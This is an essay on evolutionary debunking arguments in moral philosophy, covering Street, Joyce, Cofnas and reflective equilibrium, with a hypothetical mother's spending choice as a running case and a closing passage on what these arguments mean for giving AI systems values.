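Some philosophers think that moral judgement can be reasoned in a stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evolution and morality describes an "autonomy assumption" that people can, to varying degrees, think by the standards of a subject instead of following instinct. Mathematicians, for example, usually accept a theorem because of its proof. Evolution gave people brains that can do mathematics, and perhaps a wish to impress others by doing it, but not the steps of the proof. The assumption is only that people have this ability, so it could be true even if they seldom use it in moral matters.

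Anyone who denies that people can ever think this way undermines their own position. If instinct produced every belief, it would also have produced biologists' belief in evolution, and nobody would have grounds to trust the theory that was supposed to explain belief away. This is a good argument against a general denial, but a critic can avoid it by denying only that people can think this way about morality.

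The encyclopedia entry replies that it would be odd if people could invent quantum field theory but could think about right and wrong only along lines laid down by evolution. A person who learns that evolution has biased people towards their own group can also correct for this and adopt a more equal view. The comparison with physics is weak, though, because physicists can test theories by experiment and mathematicians can check proofs, while moral philosophers often check principles against their intuitions about cases, which may themselves be in doubt. So people can probably reason about morality, but it is harder for them to tell when they have gone wrong.

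Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell use history to support the autonomy assumption. If natural selection favoured cooperation within groups that competed with each other, it should have left people loyal to insiders and wary of outsiders. Yet many people have come to think that slavery is wrong, that foreigners have rights, and that animals' suffering matters. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolved group loyalty can't easily explain this widening of concern. They attribute it partly to "open-ended normativity", the ability to examine and revise existing norms without a fixed limit.

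### Progress without moral truth

Michael Huemer goes further and argues that societies have converged on liberal values because people have come to recognise that those values are objectively correct. Cofnas explains this convergence without appealing to moral truth. He argues that many people adopt liberal values because they benefit from them. Societies also become better at suppressing violence as they grow richer, and people who feel safe find it easier to empathise with others.

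Self-interest explains some of these changes much better than others. Workers and women gained from equal rights and could demand them, but farm animals can't demand anything, and people who give up meat lose something they enjoy. Concern for farm animals therefore has to come mostly from empathy. Cofnas thinks moral beliefs based on empathy are open to a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses support because its cause had nothing to do with its truth.

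Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think Sidgwick's principle, which they call universal benevolence, escapes such arguments because natural selection can't explain why anybody believes it. Cofnas answers that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how they *could* have arisen, and he offers one for universal benevolence. If such accounts are enough to discredit ordinary intuitions, his discredits universal benevolence too, and if they aren't, Singer's case against ordinary intuitions fails. This is a serious problem for Singer, who would need to show that the evolutionary explanations of other people's intuitions are much better supported than Cofnas's explanation of his own principle.

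Cofnas's argument does less to undermine the autonomy assumption. Somebody could start from sympathy for dogs, notice that pigs suffer in much the same way, and conclude that it is wrong to keep pigs in cramped sheds. That would be reasoning, whether or not there is a moral truth to discover. The example also shows how argument might work by redirecting sympathy, since the feeling for dogs comes first and the comparison extends it to pigs.

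Researchers could test whether people follow the argument or only their feelings, because the two can lead them to give up different meats. In the United States, Schwitzgebel and his co-authors note, pigs and chickens overwhelmingly live in factory farms, while lambs usually do not. Students who learned this and followed Rachels's reasoning would probably give up chicken and pork first, and might keep eating lamb. Students moved mainly by sympathy would probably be more reluctant to eat lamb than chicken, because lambs, like baby seals, look appealing. Another experiment could give two groups of students the same facts and film, but teach one group a sound argument and the other an argument with a serious logical flaw. If the flawed argument changed as many diets as the sound one, that would be strong evidence that the logic had made little difference.

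Existing studies can't settle this. Green and colleagues found that people cut down on red and processed meat more readily than on meat in general, which could lead them to eat more chicken, the opposite of what Rachels argued for. But those studies were aimed specifically at reducing red and processed meat, so they don't show what people would do after hearing an argument about suffering.

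## Describing moral agents and justifying moral systems

Suppose a mother called Nadia pays £1,000 to send her daughter on a school ski trip. She knows of a charity that could use the same money to save another child's sight. When a friend mentions this, she says that parents should put their own children first. A psychologist can try to explain why Nadia chose as she did, and a moral philosopher can ask whether she was right. Much of the confusion about evolution and ethics comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

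### What explains Nadia's choice

A description of Nadia as a moral agent has to start with what she inherited, but her statement about parents is probably not something she inherited. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, thinks it implausible that genes account for who accepts a full moral judgement, such as that one ought to help those who help one. Animals more plausibly inherit a wordless pull towards certain acts, which even a bird may feel when it feeds its chicks. People can put such a pull into words and endorse it, or notice it and fight it. The description therefore needs several other parts, each with its own test.

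| Part of the description | In Nadia's case | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved disposition | A pull towards protecting the child she has raised | See whether it depends on ancient cues of kinship, such as nursing a baby, more than on beliefs about who is related |
| Learned norms | Her neighbours think good parents pay for such trips | Compare similar parents who grew up with different rules about family |
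| Reasoning | She has concluded that every child needs somebody who puts them first | Give some parents an argument against this, and see whether their spending changes |
| Self-interest | Other parents will think well of her, and her daughter may look after her in old age | Compare gifts that other people can see with gifts they can't |
| Gap between words and conduct | She says family comes first but works most weekends | Compare what parents say with their diaries and bank statements |

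Everyone needs the last row. Philosophy professors' opinions about meat poorly predicted how often they ate it, and a survey of Nadia's opinions could predict her behaviour just as poorly.

The other parts are hard to separate because they can all lead to the same act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evolution calls overdetermination. Evidence that instinct moved Nadia therefore doesn't show that her reasons played no part. Studying adoptive parents may not separate genes from upbringing, because an instinct that relies on cues such as years of care would respond to an adopted child too. If every test in the table gave clear results, researchers would know why Nadia paid for the trip but not whether she should have.

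### What a moral system has to supply

A moral system has to give the same verdict on any two cases that don't differ in a way that matters. If Nadia may favour her daughter simply because she is her mother, it seems a manager may give his son a job over a better candidate. Most people who approve of Nadia would condemn the manager, so a system that fits their judgments has to include a relevant difference between the cases. One possible difference is that Nadia spent her own money, whereas the manager used a power his company had entrusted to him. Consistent verdicts are easier to reach under utilitarianism because it counts every child equally, and it seems to imply that Nadia should have given the money to the charity.

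The system also has to justify its verdicts. Cullity (2006), in *As You Were*, points out that "justification" can mean either what makes an act right or wrong, or what entitles a person to believe that the act is right or wrong. If Nadia's choice was permissible, perhaps it was because children need a parent who puts them first. Nadia might be entitled to think it permissible without having worked that out, for instance because her hunches about family have usually held up on reflection. She might also be entitled to a false belief. Moral systems mainly offer the first kind of justification, whereas facts about where a belief came from bear mainly on whether anyone is entitled to hold it.

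Haidt defines "moral systems" differently, as sets of values, practices, institutions and evolved psychological mechanisms that together restrain selfishness and make social life possible. By that definition, Nadia's guilt, her neighbours' gossip and the school that organised the trip could all belong to one system. This definition is useful for description because researchers can study what holds a society together without first deciding whose morality is correct.

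The definition does not require the rules to be right. A slaveholding society may restrain selfishness among the slaveholders and last for centuries, and its code would then count as a moral system that works. By the same measure, an abolitionist who disrupted that society would be damaging a moral system. The definition also does not settle whether parents in Nadia's position should pay for the ski trip or give the money away, since a society can hold together either way.

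### Summary, correction or excuse

Nadia's principle that parents should put their own children first might simply summarise her intuitions, as Aquinas's principle of double effect may summarise people's reactions to trolley problems. Her principle is a good summary if it predicts what she will say about new cases.

People can also use a principle to correct their intuitions, as when they decide on reflection that their bias against outsiders is unjustified. A system that gave strangers' children a claim on Nadia's money would correct her in the same way. Science can help by removing a false support for a moral view. The Stanford entry describes James Rachels's argument that people who base human dignity on a special act of creation lose that basis once they accept evolution, though they may find another. Similarly, if Nadia believed that nature had designed family feeling for everyone's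 good, the theory of kin selection would undermine that belief, because kin selection spreads genes whether or not anybody is better off.

Or the principle might be an excuse that Nadia accepts because it permits what she already wanted to do. The best evidence would be a case in which the principle works against her. Suppose another father persuades a friend at the school to give his son the last place on the trip, and Nadia's daughter has to stay at home. Nadia might reasonably object that he broke the school's rules. But if she finds a new exception every time the principle goes against her, she is probably not being guided by it. Somebody else might still hold the same principle for good reasons.

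### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium both summarises and corrects people's moral judgements. It starts from considered judgements, which people formed in conditions unlikely to distort them and still endorse after reflection. Instant reactions to two-sentence stories don't qualify, so, as Cullity points out, experiments on them don't directly discredit the method.

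Suppose a philosopher begins with the judgement that Nadia may pay for the ski trip and the principle that every child's interests count equally. These conflict, so she weakens the principle to let parents favour their own children. That would allow the manager to hire his son, which still seems wrong to her, so she lets parents favour their children only with their own time and money. A billionaire could then buy his daughter a fifth pony while children nearby go hungry, so she adds a duty to help strangers in serious need. That duty makes Nadia's trip look worse than it did at first, and she may have to withdraw her original judgement. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements no longer conflict.

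The method can evidently lead people to new conclusions. But the philosopher changed her principle each time because of how a case struck her, and her reactions to the manager and the pony may also come from instinct. Street thinks this problem affects all reflection on values, because people can only assess some of their values by relying on others. If evolution distorted most of the values they began with, she argues, they are using distorted values to judge other distorted values.

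Defenders can reply that this objection assumes, without showing, that the distortion affects nearly everything. According to the Stanford entry, evolutionary bias probably can't explain why some people believe that they should impoverish themselves to help distant strangers, or that everyone should stop having children.

Cullity offers another defence by comparing moral intuitions to impressions of people. If Fred makes you uneasy, that is some evidence that he is insincere, as long as your impressions have usually been right. You can check by working out what bothers you about him and by asking other people. Similarly, if an act seems shabby, you can look for what makes it so, and perhaps find that it is exploitative or disloyal. Cullity admits that this only checks one moral judgement against another, whereas you will eventually find out whether Fred is insincere. But he argues that nobody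 could know that *all* judgements about reasons are unreliable, because knowing this would require being able to tell good reasons from bad.

This is a good answer to someone who distrusts every moral judgement, but it helps less with Nadia. Asking other people can catch a personal quirk but not a bias that everyone shares, and nearly everyone she could ask has favoured a child or benefited from a parent who did.

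### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers since Hume have pointed out that statements about how things are do not, by themselves, imply how things ought to be. Natural selection disposed parents to favour their children, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that people ought to act on the dispositions evolution gave them, and few people would accept that premise once they saw what it would justify. When male lions take over a pride, they tend to kill cubs that aren't theirs. A similar disposition in stepfathers would not justify killing a child.

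The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that evolution led towards higher forms of life, and that "more evolved" conduct was therefore better. Darwin's theory does not support this view, because natural selection has no such direction.

Facts can still contribute to a moral conclusion when combined with a value judgment. For example, small children do badly unless particular adults put them first, and it matters that children do well, so particular adults have a reason to put them first. Research can establish whether children do badly without such care, but not whether it matters that they do well.

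Hume's gap also means that even if evolution explains why Nadia believes parents should favour their children, it doesn't follow that the belief is false. Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce therefore argue less directly. They ask whether anyone has reason to trust a belief with that kind of history.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good, bad, right or wrong independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. She lists six common judgements that it would explain, including that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers. Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

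Moral realists can say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the moral truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get you there only by luck. Most of our values would then probably be wrong, and reflection would not correct them, because it relies on the same values. Street finds this scepticism far-fetched, and most realists would agree.

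Otherwise, realists can say that evolution led people towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who felt they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. It is also hard to see how perceiving a moral truth would have helped anyone survive. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but many realists think moral truths don't cause anything. The simpler hypothesis also explains prejudice against outsiders, which realists can hardly attribute to an ability to perceive the truth.

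Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. In her view, Nadia is right to favour her daughter if that judgement would survive scrutiny in light of everything else Nadia values. On this view, reflective equilibrium needs no outside check, because surviving it makes a judgement true. This solves the problem, but it also implies that if people had evolved to be more like lions, and their approval of killing stepchildren had survived all their reflection, they would not be making a mistake.

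Street acknowledges that her evolutionary story is speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* disputes its credibility. The judgement about one's own children is probably the safest item on her list, since so many animals look after their young. But Street points out that even if the story is wrong, any good causal explanation of people's values that makes no mention of moral truth creates the same dilemma for realists. If Nadia learned her partiality entirely from her neighbours, a realist would still have to explain why the neighbours were likely to be right.

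### Joyce's pill

Joyce's argument is about whether moral beliefs are justified. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts one of his thought experiments, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Joyce thinks that natural selection acted like the pill, by giving people moral concepts because those concepts helped them cooperate, whether or not anything was really right or wrong. He compares this to belief in witches, which historians can explain without supposing that there were any witches, and which nobody now treats as evidence for them.

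This alone would only make Joyce an agnostic. The lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) explain that he needs further considerations to conclude that moral judgements are probably false. According to Walsh's *Evolutionary Ethics without the Error*, the main one is that moral demands are supposed to bind people whatever they want, and Joyce doesn't think anything in nature could bind them that way.

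If Joyce is right, Nadia doesn't know that she may favour her daughter. But her friend doesn't know that Nadia should have given the £1,000 to the charity either, because the belief that we ought to help suffering strangers would also lose its justification. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one use of the money over the other.

### Realist replies

Some realists accept that evolution deeply influenced moral beliefs and argue that it led people roughly towards the truth. David Copp thinks that moral truths are about which codes would let a society meet its basic needs, such as stability and cooperation. Haidt's definition describes what moral codes do, and Copp uses something close to that function as the standard for a correct code. Natural selection favoured people who could live together, so on his view it would have given them many moral beliefs that are approximately right.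 David Enoch suggests that survival and reproduction might be good, in which case beliefs that promoted them would tend to be correct. Street replies that Copp's theory seems plausible to people only because of their evolved intuitions, and the same worry applies to Enoch's premise that survival is good.

Other realists deny that evolution influenced our moral beliefs so deeply. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. If those features do make it wrong, the person believes it because they have understood something. Street and Joyce can reject this explanation only if they have already shown that there is nothing to understand. This seems to be the best reply, particularly if people can reason about a subject by its own standards rather than by instinct. But it shows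 only that moral knowledge is possible, and it is much less convincing for beliefs that evolutionary theory would predict, above all the belief that parents should favour their own children.

A few realists try to avoid the dilemma by redefining moral truth. T. M. Scanlon's version doesn't require people to have evolved an ability to track moral truths, but *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that a revised dilemma still applies to it. Walsh denies that moral demands have to bind every conceivable being, and bases moral facts on the human capacity for empathetic care. That might explain why Nadia should care for her daughter, though the capacity also extends to the other child. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, objects to Joyce's more recent claim that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs.

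The same distinction matters for giving AI systems suitable values, since the values people have may not be the ones they ought to have. In *Evolution and Ethics*, Roger Dearnaley derives "ought" from evolution, but only in the sense that an engineer ought to choose a beam that won't break, and deliberately leaves moral authority aside. Dearnaley has since proposed that AI designers use evolutionary psychology to define "human values" as the intuitions nearly everyone has because of shared genes. Readers objected that evolution also gave people tribalism and a desire for dominance, and that human values conflict with one another. Dearnaley replied that evolution also gave people the ability to reflect on their values and change them. Dale and Saad warn that debunking arguments could show that some human values are a bad model for AI, or could change an AI's values if it first encountered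 the arguments after training. For instance, an AI that had learned to reject favouritism towards one's own group might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

A narrower debunking argument applies to Nadia even if people know many moral truths. Like the cheated ticket buyer, she would have felt sure of her view whether or not it was true, so her certainty is weak evidence for it. The argument that small children need particular adults to put them first doesn't depend on her certainty, but it justifies much less than she wants. It gives her a good reason to feed and comfort her daughter before anyone else's child, but hardly any reason to choose a ski trip over another child's sight. To defend the trip, she would need a different argument, perhaps that people may spend some of what they earn as they like, and she would have to accept the same argument from the billionaire.
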